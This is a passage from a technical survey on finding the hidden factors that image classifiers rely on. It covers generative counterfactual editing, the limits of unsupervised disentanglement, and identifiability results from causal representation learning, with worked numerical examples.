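Excluding the last column, the gap shrank for only five of the 12 retrained classifiers. All three methods widened the gap for sign brightness. Retraining could also lower overall accuracy. The adversary for face lighting reduced it from 81.3% to 74.1% on real faces.

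The original classifier's gap for sign size was also far smaller on real images (3.3 points) than on generated ones (22.9). One reason may be that the generated images include as many extreme values of the code as moderate ones. Another may be poor image quality, since the classifier was right on 98.5% of real signs but on at most 88.7% of the generated signs in any bin for that code. If each bin held about 1,000 real signs and true accuracy were 98.5% in all of them, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 1.2 points. The fall from 3.33 to 2.83 for sign area is therefore too small to interpret.

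For the last column, Paul and Burlina assumed that a developer had some real images with the factor labelled. They tried every code with every retraining method, 30 combinations in all, and kept the best one. This reduced the gap and raised overall accuracy for all four factors, although some of the improvement may be luck, because they chose the best of so many results. The chosen code was never the one that seemed to control the factor. For sign area, for example, the best result came from varying code 4, although code 1 seemed to control size. Either the codes did not control what they seemed to, or the extra training helped for some other reason.

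Paul and Burlina note that their generator, like most methods for discovering factors, mainly finds properties of the whole image. In a street scene, a tester may care about a factor that affects only one car or pedestrian, which this kind of search could easily miss.

### Searching with the target model's help

A generator trained without the target model may leave out the details that model relies on. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which includes the target classifier in the generator's training. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a StyleGAN2 generator rebuilds the image from that list and the classifier's output. Training penalises the generator if the classifier responds differently to the rebuilt image than to the original.

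StylEx then searches the generator's style coordinates, which are internal numbers that control the appearance of the image:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier doesn't assign to a chosen class, such as "dog".
2. Move each coordinate up and down in every image and measure the change in the classifier's score for that class.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
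4. Set aside the images on which that change had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.

Step 4 helps the search find coordinates that matter for different images. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top coordinates controlled features such as eye shape, whether the mouth was open, and whether the ears were pointed or dropped.

Training the generator with the classifier made a large difference when the classes differed in small details. On retinal photographs, changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classification of every image tested. It flipped none when the generator had trained without the classifier, because that generator produced only healthy-looking eyes. The share of images whose classification flipped rose from 58.2% to 91.2% for healthy and diseased leaves, but only from 93.0% to 93.9% for perceived age. Some of these flips may result from the design. The generator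 receives the classifier's output as an input, so it can learn to turn one class into the other, and a single coordinate may produce much of that change.

In *Explaining in Style*, the aim is to find whatever the classifier uses, whether or not it should. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, looked specifically for properties other than the one the classifier is meant to recognise. They keep the generator and classifier fixed and adjust a single direction to increase

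V = (1/(N − 1)) Σ |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ|,

where p₁ to p_N are the classifier's probabilities at N points along the direction. Using successive differences allows the search to find effects that cancel out between the two ends. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the ends are equal but V is 0.6.

The easiest way to change a gender classifier's output is to change the person's apparent gender, but this would reveal nothing about bias. Li and Xu therefore use labelled examples to find the latent direction for the target property, and penalise candidate directions similar to it. They can also penalise directions for biases the tester already knows. After they excluded age, glasses, pose and smiling, the search on gender classifiers found lighting and baldness or hair length.

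For classifiers of objects and scenes, they used a simpler method. A generator trained only on cats produces only cats, so the search can't change the class and needs no penalty. The search found that a cat classifier was sensitive to the shade of the fur, a bedroom classifier to the number of beds, and a tower classifier to whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower.

Tests with planted biases gave weaker results. Li and Xu trained classifiers on two collections of simple images in which two properties, such as an object's shape and size, varied together. They then compared the direction their search found with the direction of the planted bias, using the absolute cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.23 and 0.17 on the two collections, while a random direction in their ten-dimensional latent space would average about 0.26. By this measure, the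 search located the bias no better than chance, although it did avoid the target property (absolute cosines of 0.10 and 0.13).

The cosine may be too harsh a test. Some latent dimensions may hardly affect the image, so two directions can have a low cosine and still produce similar pictures. In the examples that Li and Xu show, the planted property does change as intended. On faces, the search averaged a cosine of 0.06 for one classifier and 0.17 for the other, compared with about 0.04 expected for random directions in the 512-dimensional latent space.

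### Directions in diffusion models

GANs have latent spaces that are easy to search, but a diffusion model has no equally convenient list of numbers to adjust. A diffusion autoencoder, which Rasal and colleagues use for semantic abduction, adds an encoder that produces such a list. Changing these numbers changes the content of the image, while keeping the same noise helps preserve the remaining detail.

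Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025), in *DiffEx*, combined this design with StylEx's approach. They add the classifier's score to the list of numbers and penalise the model if the rebuilt image gets a different score. To find directions, they train small networks to shift the list, each making its own kind of change consistently across images. They keep the directions that change the classifier's score most on average.

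In face photographs, moving images of men towards "female" added what looked like lipstick, and moving images of women towards "male" tended to shorten their hair. Bourou and colleagues also applied the method to microscope images of breast cancer cells, some of them treated with a drug. One direction towards "treated" removed the cytoplasm and most of the cells, leaving a single nucleus in the centre. Another removed the cytoplasm but kept some nuclei. A third moved the nuclei closer together and weakened the red channel. Training had made these directions distinct, but each still changed at least two things.

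Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use an encoder that already exists, such as the image half of CLIP, and train only the diffusion model that turns its output back into images. They get directions either from labelled properties or by finding the directions along which the encoder's output varies most. To test a classifier, they first approximate it with a linear score w · z, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Moving a distance

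t = −2(w · z)/(w · v)

along the direction v reverses the sign of the score. If w · z = 0.5 and w · v = 0.5, the distance is −2 and the new score is −0.5. If the direction hardly affects the classifier, so that w · v = 0.01, the distance is −100. An edit that large would probably produce an image unlike anything in the training data. Bender and Morik say that some of their edits do leave the range that the generator can handle.

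The main advantage of this approach is speed. On face photographs, it produced about 12 edited images per second, while the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, a method that searches step by step for each edit, took about 50 seconds per image. At these rates, testing 6,144 directions on 100 images each would take about 14 hours with this approach and almost a year with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. However, the slower method changed the classifier's answer more often, in 92% of cases compared with 42%. These figures exclude changes that a second classifier, trained to imitate the first, did not share, since imperceptible noise may have caused them.

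In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) extend the method and limit each edit to the range found in real data. They also use a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few entries from a long list of learned features. The dictionary was not built for any particular classifier, so they rank its directions by how often edits along them flip the tested classifier's prediction. They count an edit only if it demonstrably changed the intended feature.

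They demonstrated this on a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars. The dominant feature in the training images was "trains", which doesn't explain how the classifier tells the two kinds of car apart. Ranking features by flips instead identified rail tracks and graffiti. Earlier researchers had reported the reliance on graffiti, but not on tracks. After they retrained the classifier on images with edited tracks, its accuracy averaged over groups (each kind of car with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

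### Flipping an answer and finding a fault

Many of these methods produce what their designers call counterfactual explanations. The term has a different meaning from the counterfactual in a causal model, which shows the same scene with one factor changed. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, define a counterfactual explanation as the realistic image x′ closest to the original x that makes the classifier f give a chosen answer y′:

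x′ = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′.

Here d measures how much the image has changed. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) also looks for a small change that flips the answer, but guides the search with concepts that people can understand.

Neither definition requires the correct answer to stay the same. If an edit gives a cat drooping ears and a longer muzzle until the classifier's output changes to "dog", the new label may be correct, but if the output changes when the edit only adds a collar, the classifier has a fault. A high rate of flips shows that a method can control the classifier's output, but not how many of the flips are faults.

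A search for the smallest change can also miss faults. Replacing a whole background alters many pixels, so the search may return a small change to the ears even if the classifier depends heavily on the background. Zeid and Bender partly address this by generating several edits for each image and preventing later edits from altering regions that earlier ones changed. This can reveal more than one cue, but not two cues in the same place, such as the colour and texture of the same fur.

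To find faults, a tester has to keep the correct answer fixed. Paul and Burlina give the generator the class label, and Li and Xu penalise changes to the target property or use a generator that can produce only one class. None of these methods guarantees that the answer stays fixed. A code that darkens the skin in a photograph of a young person might also add wrinkles, whatever label the generator received. The penalty may also steer the search away from a bias the tester wants to find, such as one involving hair length, if long hair and apparent gender have similar directions in the latent space. Li and Xu reply that their penalty is only a soft one, and that a stricter version failed to find the biases.

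Bender and Morik instead check the edits afterwards. A person, or a program with access to labels, decides whether each edit changed the property that defines the class. They add the edited image to the training data with its original label if that property is unchanged, and discard it otherwise. They tested this on classifiers trained on data with a strong false association. In one task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, which almost always matched the brightness of the background. Retraining raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.1% to 91.9%. In the other task, the classifier had to recognise blond hair and the false cue was gender. Retraining raised average accuracy there from 74.3% to 78.3%.

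To save labour, the person can judge each direction once instead of judging every image. This is riskier when a direction changes several things. If a direction makes hair blonder and faces more feminine, and the person marks it as irrelevant to the class, the training data will include people with blond hair labelled "not blond".

### Naming a direction

Even when a direction reliably changes the target model's output, a person still has to work out what it does. In an experiment in *Explaining in Style*, people watched four animations of one coordinate changing and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate but one, all the descriptions had a word in common, such as "glasses" for the top coordinate of the perceived-age classifier. This was true of fewer than half the coordinates found with an earlier method.

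That experiment used faces, cats and dogs, because people are likely to describe familiar things in similar words. Agreement is harder to reach on images of cells or retinas, where an untrained observer may not know what to look for. Agreement on a word also doesn't prove that the named property caused the effect. If glasses appear and the skin around the eyes also gets slightly more wrinkled, everyone may say "glasses" even though the classifier is responding to the wrinkles.

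Li and Xu asked ten people to name the directions their search had found, and allowed them to answer "cannot tell". In one test on faces, the most common answer was age, which the search was supposed to exclude, and 36% of the answers were skin tone. Li and Xu suspect that the direction changed both. Another direction made men balder but changed the length of women's hair, so Li and Xu merged the descriptions into "bald or hair length". A direction they identified as lighting also affected beards. A developer might respond by collecting more photographs taken in poor light or more photographs of bearded people, depending on which change they noticed.

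Automatic names can be just as misleading. In the experiment with railway cars, one of the highest-ranked features was automatically named "bin". Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared images before and after the edit and saw that it changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the class. The feature named "tracks" corresponded to a central view down a receding track, rather than to rails anywhere in the picture. A tester who relied on the name might have added photographs with rails at the side, which would not have fixed the weakness.

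A tester can treat a name as a hypothesis and check it with the editing methods described earlier, for example by changing only the light or only the beard in a set of photographs. This can show which of the two matters, but only if the tester has noticed both.

Sometimes there is no single correct set of directions. Bender and Morik applied their unsupervised method to images of a small square at varying positions. One direction controlled the square's brightness and another the background's, but two others each changed both the square's horizontal and vertical position. The researchers point out that a pair of diagonal axes describes position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical one, and unlabelled images give no reason to prefer either pair without further assumptions.

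## Why unlabelled data do not determine the factors

The ambiguity in the position of Bender and Morik's square also affects factors that seem to have nothing in common, such as an object's size and brightness. It limits what any algorithm can learn about factors from images alone, and researchers have studied it mainly in work on disentanglement.

A disentangled representation has one coordinate for each factor of variation. No formal definition is generally accepted, but *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual idea that changing one factor should change only one coordinate. A generator with such coordinates would suit a tester well, because each latent variable would control a single property and nobody would have had to label the data.

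The best-known attempt to learn such a representation is the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that developers train to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the probability distribution over latent variables that the encoder produces for the image x. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution in which the latent variables are independent standard normals, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second limits how much information the latent variables can carry about each image. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1. Raising β tightens the limit, which is meant to make the network use each of its few informative latent variables for a single factor. However, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) found that disentangled representations often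 gave blurry reconstructions. Later methods, such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, directly penalise statistical dependence between the latent variables.

### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

All these methods encourage the latent variables to be independent, but independence alone can't identify the factors. Suppose that photographs of a ball vary in two independent factors, size s and brightness b, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. We can rotate the axes by 45 degrees and define two new coordinates:

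u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2.

The variables u and v each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so u and v are also two independent standard normals. A generator that takes u and v as its inputs can convert them back with s = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, then draw the ball. It produces the same images, in the same proportions, as a generator that takes s and b, so no number of unlabelled photographs can show which pair is right.

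Suppose the target model's output is b. In the original coordinates, a unit step in brightness changes the output by 1, and a step in size doesn't change it. In the new coordinates the output is (u + v)/√2, so a unit step along either one changes it by 1/√2, or about 0.71. A tester who varied one coordinate at a time would report two equally important factors, "larger and brighter" and "smaller and brighter", for a model that ignores size. The output does change along both coordinates, but attributing its sensitivity to these two factors is arbitrary, because the data did not determine the axes. A rotation of 30 degrees would have given changes of 0.87 and 0.50.

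Searching over all directions, as Li and Xu do, would help in this case. The output changes fastest when u and v increase equally, which changes only the brightness. But if the output were s + b, it would change fastest along u, and the search would find one factor instead of two.

A plain rotation works only for normal distributions. If size and brightness were uniformly distributed, their values would fill a square, and rotating it would give a diamond, which has a different distribution. Locatello and colleagues prove that a more general transformation works for any two or more independent factors with a probability density:

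1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, so that every factor becomes uniform.
2. Replace each percentile with the corresponding value of a standard normal.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) with no zero entries.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

For example, take a ball at the 90th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness. Its normal values are 1.28 and 0. The 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.91 and −0.91, which are the 82nd and 18th percentiles. Across all balls, the new coordinates are independent and have the same distributions as the original factors, yet each depends on both size and brightness. Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3. So if a method that uses only images finds a representation that is disentangled for one generator, the same representation is entangled for another generator that fits the images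 equally well.

This result has a forerunner in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. When the mixing function is linear, the sources can usually be recovered if they are not normally distributed (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could pass as one of the independent sources. For example, if we replace one pixel's value with its percentile among images that have the same value for another pixel, that percentile is uniform whatever the other pixel's value. The two are therefore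 independent, so the other pixel qualifies as a "factor".

Locatello and colleagues conclude that a disentanglement method needs assumptions that go beyond the data and suit the process that produced the images. They don't conclude that disentanglement is hopeless in practice.

### Seeds, settings and scores

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out whether existing methods had suitable assumptions built in. They applied the β-VAE and five related methods to seven datasets of simple images, with six penalty strengths and fifty random seeds for each. Because they knew the true factors, they could score every model with six disentanglement metrics.

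One of these, the mutual information gap, finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor. It subtracts the lower amount from the higher, divides by the factor's entropy and averages over all factors. The rotated coordinates u and v would score 0, because u is as informative as v about both brightness and size. The BetaVAE metric holds one factor fixed while the others vary, and checks whether a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the coordinates. A third, DCI disentanglement, measures how far each coordinate helps predict only one factor.

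The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a poor setting scored higher than a good one because it had a luckier seed. Five of the six metrics tended to agree, though only mildly on some datasets. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the metrics do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

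The results' dependence on the seed would matter less if developers could recognise the good models. But all six metrics need labelled factors or access to the true generator, which a tester searching for unknown factors doesn't have. Locatello and colleagues tested substitutes that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, but found no consistent relationship with the metrics. They also tested whether settings chosen on one collection of images worked on another. With the same images and metric but a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on different images. When the metric also changed, it was 54.9%, only slightly better than picking at random.

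The penalties mostly achieved their immediate aim. Latent variables sampled from the encoder's distributions became less correlated as the penalty increased. But users normally take the mean of each distribution as the representation, and with most methods the means became more correlated. The researchers also found no reliable sign that higher disentanglement scores let a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples, though they caution that this might change with reliably disentangled models.

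### Factors that vary together

Real factors are often correlated, but in most of the standard test datasets every factor varies independently of the others. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of height and foot length. A model with one independent latent variable for each would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur. The paper proves that when the true factors are dependent and the model's latent variables are independent, the model can match the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled, so training that rewards a close match works against disentanglement.

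Suppose the ball's size and brightness have a correlation of 0.8. They are no longer independent, so they can't be the latent variables of such a model. But u and v are still uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so they can be its latent variables. After we rescale each to a variance of 1, a unit step along u raises brightness by 0.95 and a unit step along v raises it by 0.32. A tester of the target model that responds only to brightness would now report that "larger and brighter" matters three times as much as "smaller and brighter".

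Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on image collections in which they had made two factors vary together. The clearest case involved an object's size and the angle of view. Under the strongest correlation, this pair had an average entanglement score of 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. With no correlation, it scored 0.08. Changing one coordinate typically moved both factors along the line of training images, and changing another moved them across it. The effect was much weaker on two other collections, where the correlated pairs scored 0.17 and 0.20 and the other pairs had medians of 0.13 and 0.16. Standard metrics that cover all factors at once did not reveal the entanglement.

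A generator trained on the invented cow photographs might likewise have a single coordinate for "sandy and distant", and varying it would change both factors together, leaving them confounded.

A few labels can help separate entangled factors. Träuble and colleagues used 100 images with known size and angle to fit a linear regression from the two entangled coordinates to the two factors, then replaced the coordinates with the predictions. The score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The linear version can fail for factors with no natural order, such as colour. It also requires knowing which two factors are entangled, so it can't help a tester who is still looking for them. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better still and did not require naming the factors.

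### Combinations missing from the training data

A tester may need a combination that the generator's training images lack, such as the green zero that Sauer and Geiger describe. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) defines such a combination as two values x and y that each occur in the data but never together:

p(X = x) > 0, p(Y = y) > 0, but p(X = x, Y = y) = 0.

*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* argues that a model that has learned the separate factors should be able to recombine them. If that were true, disentanglement would be valuable for testing even if it required some labels.

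The evidence doesn't support a simple link between disentanglement and success on new combinations of factor values. In *The role of disentanglement in generalisation* (2021), Montero and colleagues tested variational autoencoders on combinations deliberately left out of training, and Xu and colleagues did the same with combinations left out at random. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), both groups found that disentanglement was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with success on the new combinations.

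A model can produce some new combinations of factors without having separated the factors. Träuble and colleagues took the best-scoring of 180 models trained on the strongly correlated sizes and angles, and gave it images of large objects at small angles, which had effectively zero probability in its training data. The model reconstructed them, although two of its coordinates still mixed size and angle. The new images also extended the regular grid that the training images formed in those two coordinates. This result comes from one selected model on simple images.

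A disentangled model can fail because training doesn't determine what its decoder should draw for latent values that never occurred together. When factors interact, knowing each factor's separate effect isn't enough. For example, a chair's shadow depends on both the chair's shape and the lamp's position, so a network that has seen every chair and every lamp position may still draw the wrong shadow for a new pairing. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes this as the hard case. It cites earlier work in which highly disentangled models failed on new combinations of interacting factors, and describes the relationship between disentanglement and recombination as still unclear.

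Values that never occurred in training are harder still. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) examined how well the factors could be predicted from a representation when the images differed from the training data, for instance because a cube had a new colour. The degree of disentanglement seemed to make no difference, which suggests that the representations no longer separate the factors on such images.

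### Restricting how factors form an image

The impossibility theorem allows any invertible mixing function. If only some functions are allowed, a transformation such as the rotation may turn an allowed function into one that isn't, and we can then use the data to rule out that transformation. Several groups have used this idea to prove that unlabelled data determine the factors under certain conditions. These proofs don't contradict the theorem, because their conditions are the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues called for.

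Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume local isometry, meaning that a small step in the latent variables changes the image by an equal amount, whatever the step's direction or starting point. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latent variables, the condition is JᵀJ = I. A white square moving across a black background satisfies it. Horan et al. first recover the factors up to a linear transformation using Hessian Eigenmaps, which analyses small neighbourhoods of similar images and fits them together. They then use linear ICA to undo the transformation, which works if the factors' distributions are far enough from normal.

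That last requirement means local isometry does not resolve the ball example. Rotating the latent variables of an isometric function gives another isometric function, and rotating two independent standard normals leaves their distribution unchanged.

Horan and colleagues tested the method on realistic images by using StyleGAN2 to generate eight collections of pictures, such as cats, cars and kitchens. Each collection varied along two known latent directions, and the method recovered them in all eight. For cats that varied in pose and colour, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders they tried. But a real collection varies in many more than two ways, and the factors treated as true here were directions in a generator's latent space, which may each change more than one property.

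Local isometry is also a strong assumption about images. It allows each factor to be rescaled, but it does not allow one factor to change how strongly another affects the image. When a white square of 10 by 10 pixels dims slightly, 100 pixels change. When a square of 20 by 20 pixels dims by the same amount, 400 pixels change, and the Euclidean distance between the images before and after dimming is twice as large. Size and brightness therefore violate the assumption even if neither is normally distributed.

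Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, drop the requirement that steps be equally large and keep only the requirement that they be perpendicular. For any two factors, the lists of pixel changes that they cause must have a dot product of zero:

(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0,

where f is the mixing function. Together with a technical condition on how the factors may interact, this determines independent factors as long as at most one of them is normal. A second result allows dependent factors if each has a limited range and every combination of their values is possible.

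Simon and colleagues illustrate the second result with the position of a ball on a rectangular field. The ball's distances along and across the field meet the perpendicularity condition, as do its distance and direction from a fixed point. Only the first pair can take every combination of values, because how far the ball can be from the point depends on its direction.

The researchers tested the theory on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the perpendicularity constraint consistently failed to recover the factors, while models with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. The theory also helps explain why variational autoencoders sometimes disentangle factors. Their encoders usually treat the uncertainty in each latent variable as independent of the others, which indirectly favours perpendicular effects. When Simon and colleagues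 gave a β-VAE an encoder without this restriction, its DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one collection of images and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another. The maximum score is 1, so the 0.19 shows that the usual encoder can still disentangle poorly.

The ball example fails these conditions too. Its two factors are normally distributed, so they have no limits. If we cut both off at three standard deviations, every combination within the limits would be possible, but we could distinguish the true axes from rotated ones only by the roughly 0.6% of images near the corners of the range. A finite collection might contain very few of these images. The pixel changes caused by size and brightness are also not perpendicular, because making a bright ball larger and making it brighter both lighten the pixels at its edge.

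Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, make a different assumption. They divide the latent variables into blocks and require the image to be a sum of separate images, one for each block:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

where z₁, z₂ and so on are now blocks of latent variables. With two balls, one block could hold the position of the first ball and another the position of the second. If the separate images depend on their blocks in a sufficiently nonlinear way, a model with this structure that reconstructs the data perfectly must separate the blocks. Nonlinearity matters because a sum of linear functions remains a sum after any rotation of its inputs. The factors may be dependent, and many combinations may be missing from the data.

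Lachapelle and colleagues also prove that such a model can generate combinations missing from the training images. If each ball is high in some of those images but the two are never high together, the model can still generate an image with both high. A tester needs this ability. It follows from the additive structure, which excludes interaction between the blocks.

The guarantee doesn't extend to factors within a block. The model separates one ball from the other, but it may describe each ball's position with diagonal axes, and it may mix a ball's size with its brightness. The additivity assumption fails when one object hides another, because the image is then no longer a sum. The Counterfactual Generative Network, for example, is not additive because its mask removes part of the background. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theory also excludes scenes with two indistinguishable objects.

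*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) places additive decoders, perpendicular effects and related conditions in one framework. Its results depend on how the factors produce the image, and they hold for many distributions of the factors. They therefore suit correlated data better than results that assume statistically independent factors, but a tester must still judge whether the images meet the conditions.

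A good fit to the data can't establish that a model has recovered the factors. In the simulations by Simon and colleagues, the models that failed to recover them fit the data as well as those that succeeded. A tester can measure whether a learned representation is approximately isometric by comparing distances between nearby images with distances between their coordinates. But Horan and colleagues point out that an approximately isometric description of a collection of images always exists, whether or not its coordinates correspond to the factors.

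## What causal representation learning adds

Causal representation learning mostly relies on extra data instead of restrictions on how factors form an image. It again assumes x = g(z) with an unknown mixing function g, but the latent variables in z may now cause one another, as in a structural causal model. Researchers observe x in several environments, which are sets of conditions under which data is collected, such as different hospitals or experiments. The causal mechanisms of some latent variables differ between environments, while g stays the same. The aim is to recover the latent variables and the graph of causal relations among them. This is more ambitious than fitting a deep structural causal model, where the tester already knows the variables and supplies the graph.

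The latent variables are identifiable if every model that meets the stated assumptions and fits the data from all the environments has the same latent variables. Researchers usually ignore differences in the variables' order and scale. A tester can vary brightness whichever coordinate represents it and whatever scale its values use.

### How an intervention fixes the axes

In the ball example, size s and brightness b are independent standard normals, and the rotated coordinates u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2 fit ordinary photographs equally well. Suppose a photographer takes more photographs with a steadier lamp, which cuts the variance of brightness from 1 to 0.25 and leaves size alone. In the steady-lamp photographs,

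Var(u) = Var(v) = (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 and Cov(u, v) = (0.25 − 1)/2 = −0.375.

Changing the spread of one independent factor can't make it depend on another, so u and v can't be the factors. The principal axes of the data, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest and least variation, now identify the factors. The data vary most along (u − v)/√2, which is size, with a variance of 1, and least along (u + v)/√2, which is brightness, with a variance of 0.25. Any other perpendicular axes would give correlated coordinates. The tester has to know that the lamp affected a single factor, but not which one.

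This works because we assumed that size and brightness don't affect each other. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example, also with a variance cut to a quarter, in which the answer is no longer unique once one latent variable may cause another. For the ball, define t = s − b. With either lamp,

t := −b + s,

so the data look exactly as they would if brightness lowered t and s were independent noise. A model with the latent variables t and b therefore fits as well as one with s and b.

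Choosing the model with t could mislead a tester. If the tester raises b by 1 and holds t fixed, size also rises by 1, because s = t + b. A target model that responds only to size would then seem sensitive to brightness. To get the right answer, the tester would have to let t fall by 1, as the causal model predicts, which would keep size the same.

An intervention on size can rule out the model with t if it is perfect, meaning it removes the variable's dependence on its causes. Suppose someone takes more photographs, choosing the balls' sizes at random. Then s is independent of b, but t = s − b still tends to fall as b rises. A perfect intervention on t would have removed that dependence, so the intervention can't have been on t.

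Squires and colleagues study linear causal models with a linear mixing function. They prove that data without interventions, plus data from one perfect intervention on each latent variable, determine the variables and the whole graph, even if nobody knows which intervention affected which variable. In the worst case, every variable needs an intervention, because different models may fit all the data if even one variable has none.

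Their proof compares precision matrices, which are the inverses of covariance matrices. The precision matrix of u and v has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the original lamp, and rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) with the steadier lamp. All four entries of the difference are 1.5, so the difference involves only one combination of the coordinates, the sum u + v, which is proportional to brightness. If the variable that changed had latent causes, the difference would generally involve two combinations, so that variable has none.

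Many real interventions are soft, meaning they change how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. In this linear setting, one soft intervention per variable generally determines only which variables are upstream of which, and each recovered variable may be mixed with those upstream of it.

### From linear mixtures to images

Pixels are rarely linear functions of the factors. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, allow the mixing function to be a polynomial, and consider interventions that hold one latent variable at a constant value. Their argument has two steps:

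1. Train an encoder and a polynomial decoder to reconstruct every image. Each learned coordinate must then be a weighted sum of the true latent variables, plus a constant. For example, if the pixels are quadratic in a single latent variable, the learned coordinate and its square can both be at most quadratic in that variable. A quadratic coordinate would have a square of degree four, so the coordinate must be linear.
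2. Take the images from one intervention and require one learned coordinate to be constant across them. The other latent variables still vary freely in these images, so the constant coordinate can't depend on them. It can depend only on the variable that the intervention fixed.

In photographs of balls with the same brightness, for instance, u and v both vary but u + v doesn't.

The result recovers the fixed variable up to a shift and a change of scale, whatever the distribution of the variables or their causal graph. It also covers images picked from an existing collection because they share a value, such as a background colour, so the tester may not need a generator. But the value has to be exactly constant, so photographs of cows on grass wouldn't qualify, because the grass varies. Interventions that change a variable without fixing it give a weaker result, in which a learned coordinate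 may mix a few variables. If the mixing function is smooth but not a polynomial, Ahuja and colleagues need data with the variable fixed at many different values, and recover the variable only approximately.

Other theorems allow more general mixing functions but assume more about the causal model or the interventions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) assumes that the latent variables form a linear model with Gaussian noise and that the data include an intervention on each one. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) doesn't require a linear model, but it relies on perfect interventions and on knowing which environments share a target. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that when each intervention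 affects one variable, knowing which environments share a target amounts to knowing the targets, apart from how they are labeled. Someone searching for unknown factors rarely has this information about the interventions.

Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions that affect several variables at once and have unknown targets. They assume that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the mechanisms vary enough between environments. They can then recover the whole graph, but a learned variable may still be mixed with some of its direct causes. If brightness affected size, for example, the size coordinate could still contain some brightness, much as t does. The method also needs many environments. Ten variables require at least 21 even if none affects another, and more if some do.

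Pairs of images can also help. Ahuja and colleagues list a 2022 result by Brehmer and colleagues that applies to counterfactual pairs and any smooth invertible mixing function. If each variable corresponds one to one with its own noise, the variables can be recovered up to their order and a one-to-one rescaling of each. A 2020 method by Locatello and colleagues assumes that only a few latent variables change between related observations. Two photographs of a ball that differ only in brightness differ equally in u and v, so an algorithm that minimizes the number of coordinates that change would select s and b instead. Image editors can produce many such pairs, but off-target changes would make them less informative.

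Developers more often make pairs by data augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes, which alters several factors at once. A 2021 theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that a network trained to give both versions of an image the same representation can recover the information about all the factors that stay fixed, called the content, though each coordinate may mix several of them. The network discards the factors that vary, called the style, so it is a poor way to study them. If every pair of ball photographs differs in both size and brightness, the network might recover the ball's shape, but it can't separate size from brightness.

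### Fewer environments and limited data

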